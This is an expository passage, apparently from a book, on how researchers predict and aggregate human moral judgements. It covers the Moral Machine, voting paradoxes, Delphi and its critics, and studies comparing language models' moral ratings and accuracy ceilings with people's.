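Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to build a system that makes a single choice on behalf of all the voters. Their data set contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. The system works in four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, which the researchers describe by 23 features.
2. An algorithm estimates how much weight each voter gives to each feature.
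3. The researchers average the weights of all the voters to produce one summary model.
4. When the car faces a choice, the system calculates a score for each available outcome from the average weights and picks the highest.

Each voter's model scores outcomes with a weighted sum, as in the kidney studies, but turns the scores into a probability of choosing outcome X over outcome Y with a different formula:

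Φ(score of X − score of Y)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 1 into about 0.84.

Averaging scores can produce a different winner from voting. Suppose two voters score swerving 1 point higher than staying on course, and a third scores staying 3 points higher than swerving. The first two would each choose to swerve 84 per cent of the time, and the third almost never would. If we asked one of the three at random, the answer would be "swerve" 56 per cent of the time. But the average difference is one third of a point in favour of staying, so the system stays on course.

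In this model, larger differences mean more consistent choices, so averaging gives more influence to people who choose consistently. A participant who considers eight features and sometimes changes her mind will have less effect on the result than someone who always applies one simple rule, even if she cares just as much about the outcome.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with a vote among the individual models, using the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a model ranks it above another option. In 3,000 test cases, the winners matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The averaging step therefore changes little, but the comparison can't establish how often the system picks what the voters themselves would pick, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people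 would vote on a new case.

The individual models may be inaccurate, because voters made only about 14 comparisons each, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with 20 invented voters and five options, models based on 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters. Random mistakes may cancel out, but a mistake that most voters share, such as overlooking the traffic signal, would remain in the average.

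They also proved that the summary model's highest-scoring option would be a winner under many common voting rules. This offers limited reassurance, because the model treats everybody's rankings as random variation around one set of scores, which removes the patterns of disagreement that make voting rules conflict.

### How combined judgements become inconsistent

Predicting what people judge is coherent even when ethical theories disagree, but incoherence can arise later, when somebody combines several people's judgements into one.

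Suppose a nurse takes an extra tube of blood for research from a drowsy patient who nodded when she asked. Three judges agree that this was permissible if and only if the patient consented and the harm was small.

| Judge | Did the patient consent? | Was the harm small? | Was it permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

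The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Two of the three judges say each condition was met, and all three accept that the act was permissible if all the conditions were met, yet two of the three deny that it was permissible.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent collective answers to a set of connected questions like these if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, counts all judges equally and treats every question the same way.

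In this example, a program that predicts verdicts from features could correctly forecast the majority's view of consent and of harm, apply the rule that everybody accepts, and output "permissible" even though two of the three judges would disagree. To forecast the majority's verdict, the builder has to predict each person's verdict and then count them. A hospital that wants its decisions to follow from its stated reasons might still prefer to settle each of the two conditions by majority and accept the unpopular result.

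Rankings can conflict in a similar way, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Suppose three simple theories of fair allocation rank patients A, B and C for one kidney.

| Theory | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the patient who would gain most life-years | A | B | C |
| Favour the patient who has waited longest | B | C | A |
| Favour the patient with most dependents | C | A | B |

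Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. So whichever patient gets the kidney, two theories rank the same other patient higher. If a committee compares the patients in pairs and drops the loser each time, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the kidney. C gets it if the committee starts with A and B, A gets it if the committee starts with B and C, and B gets it if the committee starts with C and A.

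The same cycle appears if three people, or three equal groups, each hold one of the theories. A model that gives each patient a single score cannot represent this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three groups' pooled choices would give A, B and C equal scores and predict an even split in every comparison, although two thirds of people would choose A over B.

The Borda count always produces a result, but that result can depend on options that nobody ranks first. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind.

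### Choosing what to report

A majority verdict is the simplest output but often the least informative, because "Most people will judge this wrong" is true whether 51 or 99 per cent do. Majority verdicts on connected questions can also be inconsistent with each other, as in the nurse's case.

Predicting each person's judgements separately preserves all the disagreement. This suits a tool that helps Nadia apply her own standards, since Victor's views are irrelevant to that. But the researchers need many answers from each person, and if Nadia and Victor must decide together about one kidney, two accurate predictions won't resolve their disagreement.

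Another possibility is to combine the theories themselves, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person's credence in a theory is their degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a theory favours it. The person then picks the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

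expected choiceworthiness = the sum, over all theories, of credence in the theory × the option's choiceworthiness on that theory

Suppose Owen has a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology, and is deciding whether to push the man off the footbridge. He assigns a value of 0 to not pushing under both theories. He assigns pushing a value of 4 under consequentialism, because four more people survive, and −10 under deontology. The expected choiceworthiness of pushing is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1.6, so he should not push, even though he thinks consequentialism is more likely to be true.

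The −10 is hard to justify. Deontologists hold that pushing is wrong, but their theory doesn't measure how wrong it is in units of lives saved. If Owen had written −5, the total would be 0.4 and he should push. One proposed solution rescales the theories so that the values each assigns to the options are equally spread out. This assumes that each theory has the same amount at stake, which a theory's supporters may deny. If a theory only ranks the options, Owen could use a Borda count weighted by his credences, but then removing a losing option might change the answer.

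Expected choiceworthiness gives every option one number, so it never ranks options in a cycle. It is a proposal about how an uncertain person ought to decide, and a researcher would need evidence before using it to forecast how people do decide. It also requires somebody's credences in the ethical theories, and the share of philosophers who favour consequentialism in the PhilPapers survey is not the probability that consequentialism is true.

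A distributional prediction is an estimate of the share of people who will give each verdict. In the nurse's case, the prediction would be that two thirds think the patient consented, two thirds think the harm was small and one third think the act was permissible. These shares are consistent because they describe different, overlapping groups of people, and only Amara belongs to all three. In the kidney case, two thirds of people can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A, because no one person holds all three preferences.

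The predicted shares must still be consistent with one another. If two thirds of people accept each condition and everybody accepts the rule, the share who judge the act permissible must lie between one third and two thirds. A program that forecast each question separately might put that share at 20 per cent, which is impossible if each person's judgements are consistent. The program can avoid this by forecasting the share of people who will give each combination of answers, then adding the relevant shares to get the figure for any single question.

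A forecast of shares avoids the inconsistency because it does not combine people's views into one. For the same reason, it does not settle what to do. If a hospital is told that a third of people will judge the extra blood sample permissible, it could ban the practice because most people object, let each patient decide in advance, or continue because it thinks the majority is wrong about the harm. The forecast is compatible with all three policies, so the hospital needs a further reason to choose one.

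## Predicting verdicts on everyday situations with language models

The kidney studies reduced each patient to a few numbers, so a predictor only had to learn how much weight people give to each one. Most moral questions do not come with a list of relevant features. If someone asks whether it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call, a predictor has to infer from the words alone that a recent quarrel with the friend matters and the colour of the phone does not.

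Language models learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can take any sentence as input. Delphi is the best-known attempt to train one specifically to predict moral judgements. Its builders, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, put it online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public sent it more than four million queries.

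### Training Delphi

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that Jiang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets.

| Dataset | Judgements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
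| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, marked as offensive or not |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with clear-cut verdicts |

People made fewer separate judgements than the total suggests. The researchers used templates to turn each rule of thumb into several training items. For example, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". They also changed the grammar, turned statements into questions and attached background details to actions. Paid online workers supplied the original judgements, and most of those whose backgrounds are known were white Americans.

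Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset in 2021 to test how well language models predict widely shared moral judgements. They wanted unambiguous scenarios, so they left out those on which people disagreed. This has the same effect as Rawls's stability condition, so a high score on ETHICS is weak evidence that a model can predict disputed verdicts. But ETHICS makes up only about 1 per cent of the Norm Bank, so its easy cases cannot account for Delphi's results.

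Other parts of ETHICS, which were not in Delphi's main training data, test whether a model can predict the verdict that a particular theory would give, such as utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism) or deontology. After training on 100 examples from each part, Delphi did better on them than the models it was built from. The same network can therefore learn to reproduce the verdicts of conflicting theories without its builders deciding which theory is correct.

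The researchers started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. They used UNICORN, a version that some of them had earlier helped train further on common-sense questions, because judging an act often requires knowing how the world works. For example, someone has to know that a live socket is dangerous to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch it with a coin. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. The common-sense stage mattered little, since a version of Delphi trained directly from T5 was almost as accurate.

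Given a situation, Delphi outputs a label of good, discretionary (up to the individual) or bad, along with a short phrase. For driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence, the phrase is "it is irresponsible". Given a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it outputs agreement or disagreement, again with a phrase.

### What 92.8 per cent agreement means

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi agreed with people on 92.8 per cent of items held back from training. Their 2021 paper lists the separate results that make up this figure. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, was given 30 worked examples before answering.

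| Test | Delphi (per cent) | GPT-3 (per cent) | Always giving the commonest label (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Situations: bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Statements: agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Situations: workers found the phrase plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | |
| Statements: workers found the phrase plausible | 94.3 | 81.6 | |

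The 92.8 per cent appears to be the average of the last two rows. For those rows, three workers read each of Delphi's phrases, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. This test is easier than matching a label, because "it's rude" and "it's inconsiderate" can both be plausible answers to the same question. When Delphi had to choose between three labels, it was wrong about one time in five. In many of these errors, it must have confused "good" with "discretionary", since accuracy rises by 13 points when the two labels are merged.

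The held-out items also came from the same sources and templates as the training items, which makes them easier to predict than questions from elsewhere. In one experiment, a model trained on only 0.1 per cent of the Norm Bank reached 86.9 per cent accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and they gave it no examples of how the Norm Bank labels situations. GPT-3's accuracy on "bad or not bad" rose from 52.3 to 68.9 per cent when it was given 30 examples, so part of a general-purpose model's shortfall can come from lacking examples of the labelling conventions.

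A harder test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote. They began with a simple act and added or changed details to see whether the models' verdicts would change as people's did. For instance, mowing the lawn late at night is inconsiderate, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi got this right, while GPT-3 still gave a disapproving verdict. Overall, Delphi was right in 88.7 per cent of the situations. GPT-3 scored 72.6 per cent with 30 examples and 75.4 per cent with three, so Delphi's lead over the better version was 13 points, slightly less than the 16 that the researchers emphasise.

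Varied training items seem to have helped. In a separate experiment, a smaller model learned more from a mixture of plain acts and acts with context ("speaking loudly in a library") than from seven times as many plain acts ("speaking").

### Human rights and local customs

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, roughly 105. The rate was 6 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

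The wording makes some of these errors hard to interpret. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about what morality requires or about what the law and local officials allow. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", which removes most of the ambiguity, the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

The researchers compared Delphi's output with the Declaration, not with a survey, so this test also does not measure how accurately Delphi predicts judgements. If the workers who labelled the data were prejudiced against homeless people, a perfect predictor of their judgements would fail the test.

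Delphi's mistakes about customs are wrong predictions, at least if its answers are about people in the places named. It correctly labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it labelled eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. Judgements from American workers contain little information about such customs, so collecting more from the same workers would not help much.

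The researchers tried to reduce prejudice by collecting about 200,000 more judgements on questions that visitors had asked the public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. The retrained model, Delphi+, disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the original rights statements and 0.1 per cent of those with "should".

### Adding moral rules

Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially when a terrible act comes with an attractive purpose, as in "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version that checks Delphi's answers against one another and against a set of rules. It works in five steps:

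1. GPT-3 rewords the situation, and another program splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi labels the whole situation, each rewording and each part as positive, neutral or negative.
3. A language model called COMET lists likely motives and consequences. A program searches these for terms connected with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", and each rule produces further labels.
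4. The program finds pairs of labels that contradict each other. It then looks for the set of labels that keeps the most weight while removing as many contradictions as possible. Delphi's labels for the whole situation and its rewordings have a weight of 3, and all other labels have a weight of 1.
5. The majority of the remaining labels decides the verdict.

For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi gave "achieve a greater good" a positive label, but the rule against killing and Delphi's own labels for several rewordings were negative, as was the final verdict. A user can inspect all these labels and see which came from a rule.

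The ten rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of the morality that thoughtful people use in everyday life. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse Gert's theory, and another set of rules could replace it. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7 per cent on charged questions from the demo that had been difficult for Delphi, but reduced it by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

As with other top-down methods, people had to decide how the rules interact. Under one rule, if an act seems to protect life more strongly than it involves killing, the verdict is probably neutral. If the aim is to predict actual judgements, researchers can check whether such a rule improves the predictions. But when builders add rules or data to remove a prejudice that the workers really have, they are no longer aiming to predict actual judgements. Delphi+ and the hybrid then come closer to predicting idealised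 judgements, and the builders decide which biases to remove.

### Whether Delphi describes or prescribes

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed criticism of Delphi. Its first objection is that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral. Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, but doing so is unwise rather than unethical. The revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds the example of cleaning a toilet with a national flag, where they consider Delphi's label political. Delphi's builders deliberately included social norms, but a user who sees only the word "bad" cannot tell whether it refers to health, manners or morals.

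Their second objection is to averaging people's moral judgements. In 1907 Francis Galton described a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that morality is different because nobody can measure the right answer to a moral question. Averaging can also turn a common prejudice into a verdict. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce that hostility.

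This objection is strong against treating the average as the correct answer, but much weaker against using it to predict what people will answer, since an accurate forecast has to include their hostility. Talat and colleagues accept that such a model might at best reproduce the spread of answers found by polling the people who supplied its data. But one label per situation does not show that spread. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, mention that, according to press articles, an early Delphi answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby". A later version answered "It's acceptable". A user could not learn from either answer that Americans are divided. In a 2021 poll, 59 per cent wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent wanted it to be illegal.

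Talat and colleagues' third objection is that Delphi prescribes moral norms, although its builders present it as describing people's judgements. They argue that a moral judgement is inherently a claim about how things ought to be, so a program that generates moral judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intend. Delphi also obscures who is responsible for its verdicts. The workers who labelled the data cannot control the new verdicts that the model derives from their answers, and nobody can argue with the model about those verdicts.

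Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to state moral truths. They say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

The reply is right about what Delphi learned but does not fully answer the objection. Delphi outputs verdicts such as "it's wrong" without attributing them to anyone. A visitor who asks "Can I ignore my boss's call?" and reads "it's rude" has received what looks like advice, whereas "Most American crowdworkers would probably call this rude" would be a plain forecast. Delphi's builders also used it for more than description. In one experiment, its forecasts of people's approval served as the standard for choosing a story's next sentences, so that the characters would behave better.

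### Which principles fit Delphi's answers

Delphi's builders gave its basic version no general principles, but its answers might still follow some. Fraser and colleagues investigated this with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They rewrote the questions as short statements and usually made several versions of each, because small changes in wording affected Delphi's answers.

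On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave the most importance to personal rights and freedoms, then religious purity, then community. On a second, care and fairness came first and loyalty last. Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none that permitted harming somebody for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues point out that these answers resemble the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Americans, a group similar to the people who provided most of the labels. The comparison relies on published research about such groups because nobody gave the labellers the same questionnaires.

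Fraser and colleagues then tried Delphi on the trolley cases. It labelled pulling the switch "ok" and pushing the man "not ok", as most people do. They consider the first answer inconsistent with Delphi's rejection of harm for a greater good. But someone who accepts the principle of double effect would give the same two answers. Two answers are too few to show that Delphi had learned this principle.

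Other results are clearer failures. Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on 16 odd but harmless acts, such as a man putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had given such behaviour an average rating of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 acts wrong. It also condemned the acts in all five stories about disgusting behaviour that hurt nobody, including one about a family that ate its dead dog. The researchers had expected it to tolerate these, because people who emphasise personal freedom usually do. So, like philosophers' theories, the questionnaires summarised Delphi's general tendencies reasonably well but did not reliably predict its verdicts on particular cases.

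### A high correlation and a test with changed words

By 2023, general-purpose language models seemed to predict moral ratings without special training. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

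A correlation this high means that the model placed the scenarios in nearly the same order as people did, from worst to best, but the ratings themselves could still differ. A model that rated every act one point more harshly than people would still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation is also easier to get on scenarios that range from murder to small kindnesses than on close calls. Because the comparison used average ratings, it does not show how much people disagreed. Some of the scenarios may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data, since the studies had already been published.

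Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models respond to what a scenario means or mainly to how it is worded. They changed a few words in scenarios of this kind so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, somebody cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. The new version changes one letter, replacing "shame" with "shave", so that the act is a service instead of an insult.

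Schröder and colleagues gave both versions of the scenarios to people and to several models, including GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychological experiments. People's ratings changed much more between versions than the models' did. A model can therefore match people closely on published scenarios and fail on new ones that look similar. This matters for any practical use because users will describe situations that don't appear in published studies.

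Delphi was tested on a related ability, using 259 situations that also included small changes that ought to affect the verdict. It did fairly well after training on many examples of acts in context, so the failures that Schröder and colleagues found may be partly due to training rather than a fixed limit of language models. Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones that Schröder and colleagues tested, so their test would need repeating.

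### Current models and expected reactions

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested six newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude-4.5-Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-12B. They drew 450 scenarios from Social Chemistry, the dataset that also supplied most of Delphi's training items, and collected answers from 871 people to create the NormReact dataset. In each scenario somebody breaks a social norm, for instance by taking credit for a colleague's work.

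The participants first rated how wrong the act was. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro gave ratings similar to people's. Claude-4.5-Opus rated the acts as less wrong than people did, and the three smaller, publicly downloadable models rated them as more wrong.

The participants also predicted how observers would react and judged how the observers should react, that is, whether it would be right to intervene. The observers were close friends and relatives, acquaintances, or strangers.

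People expected less intervention from observers who did not know the offender well. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of the reactions they expected from friends and relatives, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and too many angry words, although the three larger models and GPT-OSS-20B did predict "do nothing" more often for strangers. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models switched from gossip to confronting the offender, while people still preferred restraint.

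Rai and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted punishments that people also expected with the share of people's expected punishments that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The models averaged 0.48 when predicting what strangers would do, well below their scores for friends and relatives. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself, because F1 tends to be lower for rarer outcomes, and people seldom expected strangers to punish anyone.

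Two models can also reach similar scores with opposite errors. When predicting whether strangers would feel anger, contempt or disgust, Claude-4.5-Opus missed 27 per cent of the reactions that people expected, and 20 per cent of the reactions it predicted were false alarms. Llama-4-Scout-17B missed only 4 per cent, but 31 per cent of the reactions it predicted were false alarms.

The human answers are an imperfect standard. Some scenarios had as few as three raters, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately. Rai and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so even a model that matched these answers might be wrong about how observers actually react.

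### Responsibility and scarce care

A model can agree with people on one moral question and disagree on another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) describe two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has harmed his own health, for example by drinking heavily or smoking, and Patient A has not. The researchers took most of the questions and the human answers from a 2024 study. They tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, making 19 configurations in all.

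People and models gave nearly the same average rating for B's responsibility for his behaviour, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Their answers differed on who should get the kidney. People chose A 67.6 per cent of the time and B 3.2 per cent, and the rest wanted a random choice. Models with extended reasoning chose A only 9.4 per cent of the time, and those without it 24.7 per cent. Most configurations favoured a random choice in nearly every answer. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

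The models were more sensitive than people to what B could have known. People gave similar answers whether or not B had access to information about the health risks, but the models assigned him much less responsibility when he had no access or when somebody had misinformed him. Without extended reasoning, they chose A in 37.4 per cent of cases when B knew the risks and in 12.6 per cent when he could not easily have found out.

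The models' answers can be poor predictions of people's judgements even though many philosophers would defend them. Someone who thinks hospitals should treat patients equally would draw lots, and it seems reasonable to blame people less for risks they had no way of knowing about. But a researcher who used these models in place of a survey would conclude that most people favour a lottery, when only about three in ten do.

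The result also differs from earlier work on kidney allocation, in which language models rarely chose to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings of the random option, including "flip a coin", and the models still tended to choose it. The researchers think the results differ because their two patients were alike in everything except the harmful behaviour, whereas the earlier patients usually differed in several ways that a model could use to choose between them. A model's accuracy on one set of kidney cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

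### The spread of verdicts

If people split 68 to 29 to 3 on who should get a kidney, a good prediction of the distribution would give roughly those shares. The kidney study ran each configuration ten times per condition, clearing the conversation before each run to simulate a new participant. Most configurations still kept giving the same answer.

The exceptions were not much better. Llama-4-Scout almost always chose Patient A, the majority's verdict, so it would match about two thirds of individual answers, but it never chose randomly. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it picked Patient B in about 20 per cent of its answers, six times as often as people did.

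Rai and colleagues found the same lack of variety in ratings of emotion. People used the whole scale when they rated how strongly somebody would feel shame or anger, while the ratings from all six models were mostly near the middle. This is partly expected because the researchers did not ask the models to play different people. But it means that asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot replace asking many people.

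Disagreement also seems to make the models' predictions worse. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas, using the full spread of human verdicts on each. The models matched people's verdicts closely when most people agreed, but much less closely as disagreement increased.

Researchers can also train a language model on the share of people who gave each verdict instead of a single label, as Nicholas Lourie and colleagues did in 2021 with anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Hosseini and colleagues had each model answer as if it were a participant, but researchers can also ask a model what percentage of American adults would give the kidney to Patient A. A model that chooses a lottery when answering as a participant might still correctly predict that most people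 would not, but their experiment did not test this.

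## How to tell whether a predictor has succeeded

To interpret an algorithm's score, a researcher has to know what the algorithm was supposed to match and how much people's answers vary. On some moral questions no algorithm could be right more than 70 per cent of the time, and on others 95 per cent would be a poor result. Delphi's 92.8 per cent agreement with people therefore does not by itself show that Delphi is a good predictor.

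### What counts as success for each target

| Target | The predictor succeeds if it matches | A researcher can score it against |
|---|---|---|
| One person's actual judgement | The answer that person gives to a new case | That person's recorded answers |
| A population's actual judgements | The share of the population giving each answer | The shares in a random sample |
| A person's idealised judgement | The answer the person would give under conditions the builders specify | Answers the person gives after researchers have created those conditions as far as they can |
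| The correct answer | What is right | Nothing observable |

Predictions of people's actual judgements are the easiest to score, although sampling introduces some error. If 70 per cent of a population would answer "wrong", the figure in a random sample of 100 people will usually fall between 61 and 79 per cent. A researcher with such a sample has no good reason to call a forecast of 65 per cent a failure.

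Researchers need an experiment to test predictions of idealised judgements, meaning those people would make with accurate information and time to reflect. Suppose they ask 100 people who should get the last ventilator, correct any false beliefs about the patients, wait a day and ask again. If 80 people give the same answer both times, a program that repeats everyone's first answer will score 80 per cent without predicting anything about the effect of reflection. Researchers learn more by checking whether a predictor can identify the 20 people who change their answer.

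Some of those 20 might have changed their answers even without the new information, so the researchers also need a comparison group that answers twice without learning anything in between. If as many people in that group change their answers, the experiment has measured inconsistency, not the effect of better information.

No experiment can measure how well a program predicts the correct moral answers. Testing a system against ethicists' answers, as GenEth was tested, shows only how well it predicts what ethicists say. A developer can check that a program labels obvious wrongs as wrong, but it could pass every such check and still be wrong about the footbridge dilemma.

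### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose Nadia, one of the judges in the kidney example, sees the same two patients many times. She chooses patient A with probability p = 0.8 each time, and nothing the predictor knows helps it anticipate the exceptions. If the predictor outputs her usual answer with probability q, its expected accuracy is:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Because p is greater than one half, this rises with q. It reaches its maximum, p, when q = 1, meaning that the predictor always outputs her usual answer. So no predictor can be right about this case more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

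Nadia's own earlier answer is a worse guide than that. Two of her answers agree if both are her usual answer or both are the unusual one, which has this probability:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

A model that predicted 75 per cent of her answers would therefore be more accurate than a prediction based on her previous answer, but still below the ceiling. Comparing a model's accuracy with how often people give the same answer twice makes the model look better than it is.

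A researcher who knows only the probability A that two of Nadia's answers agree can reverse the formula to get p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For A = 0.68, p is 0.8. The reversed formula gives too high a figure when A is an average over many cases. If Nadia always gives the same answer to half the cases and gives her usual answer to the other half 60 per cent of the time, her answers agree 76 per cent of the time on average. The reversed formula then gives a ceiling of 86 per cent, but the true average is 80 per cent.

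In the five-session kidney study, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, which suggests that a predictor's accuracy has a ceiling of roughly 80 to 94 per cent for those cases. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because people look more consistent over a few repetitions than they are.

The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. If Nadia chooses patient B only when she is tired, a predictor with data on how well she slept could be right every time.

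The same reasoning applies to a population. If 70 per cent of people answer "wrong" and the predictor has no information about who is answering, its best strategy is always to output "wrong", which is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose three quarters of these people usually answer "wrong", one quarter usually answer "not wrong", and everybody gives their usual answer 90 per cent of the time. That also produces 70 per cent "wrong" answers overall, but a predictor given each person's usual answer could be right 90 per cent of the time.

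| What the predictor has to match | Ceiling (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The answer of one person chosen at random | 70 |
| The majority answer of three people chosen at random | 78 |
| The answer of one person whose usual answer the predictor knows | 90 |
| The majority answer of the whole population | 100 |

Many studies treat the majority view among three raters as the right answer. In this example, most of the three randomly chosen raters would hold the population's minority view about 22 per cent of the time, and the test would then count a correct prediction of the population's majority view as an error.

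*Scruples* (2020), in which Nicholas Lourie and colleagues collected verdicts on anecdotes from an online forum, estimates the ceiling for a whole set of test cases. The ceiling is the score of an imaginary "oracle" that knows exactly what share of people would choose each label in every case. Lourie and colleagues estimate that score statistically from the recorded labels. They also distinguish two reasons for a forecast near 50 per cent. The predictor may be uncertain how people will answer, or it may be confident that they will split evenly.

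### Using a neural network to find avoidable errors

When a simple model of moral judgement makes many errors, researchers need to know how many a better model could avoid. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) studied this in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, using about 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

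The researchers built two models inspired by ethical theories. The "utilitarian" model gives each of 20 kinds of character a value and adds up the values on each side. The "deontological" model leaves out who the characters are and applies one penalty for making the car swerve and another for crossing illegally. A hybrid combines the two. They compared these models with a neural network that had over 3,000 adjustable numbers and did not have to follow any theory.

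| Predictor | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9 |
| Hybrid | 75.6 |
| Hybrid after four rounds of improvement | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Empirical upper bound | 80.4 |

The hybrid predicted people better than either of the models it came from, even though the theories behind them conflict. Its accuracy was 75.6 per cent, only about one point below that of the network, which used the same facts about each case. Most of the hybrid's errors therefore probably came from variation that neither it nor the network had the information to predict.

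The researchers calculated the upper bound by predicting the majority answer to each dilemma. This bound is too high because they tested the predictions on the same answers used to make them. If only one person answered a dilemma, for example, the prediction is always correct. The true ceiling for an unknown visitor probably lies between 76.8 and 80.4 per cent.

The network also helped the researchers to improve the hybrid. An obvious approach would be to examine the cases where its forecasts are furthest from the data, but those cases may be the ones with the most misleading data. If the noise in people's answers is random, then on average:

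squared gap between model and data = squared gap between model and true pattern + noise

In the dilemma with the largest gap, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The hybrid had forecast 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4 per cent figure looks like a fault in the data.

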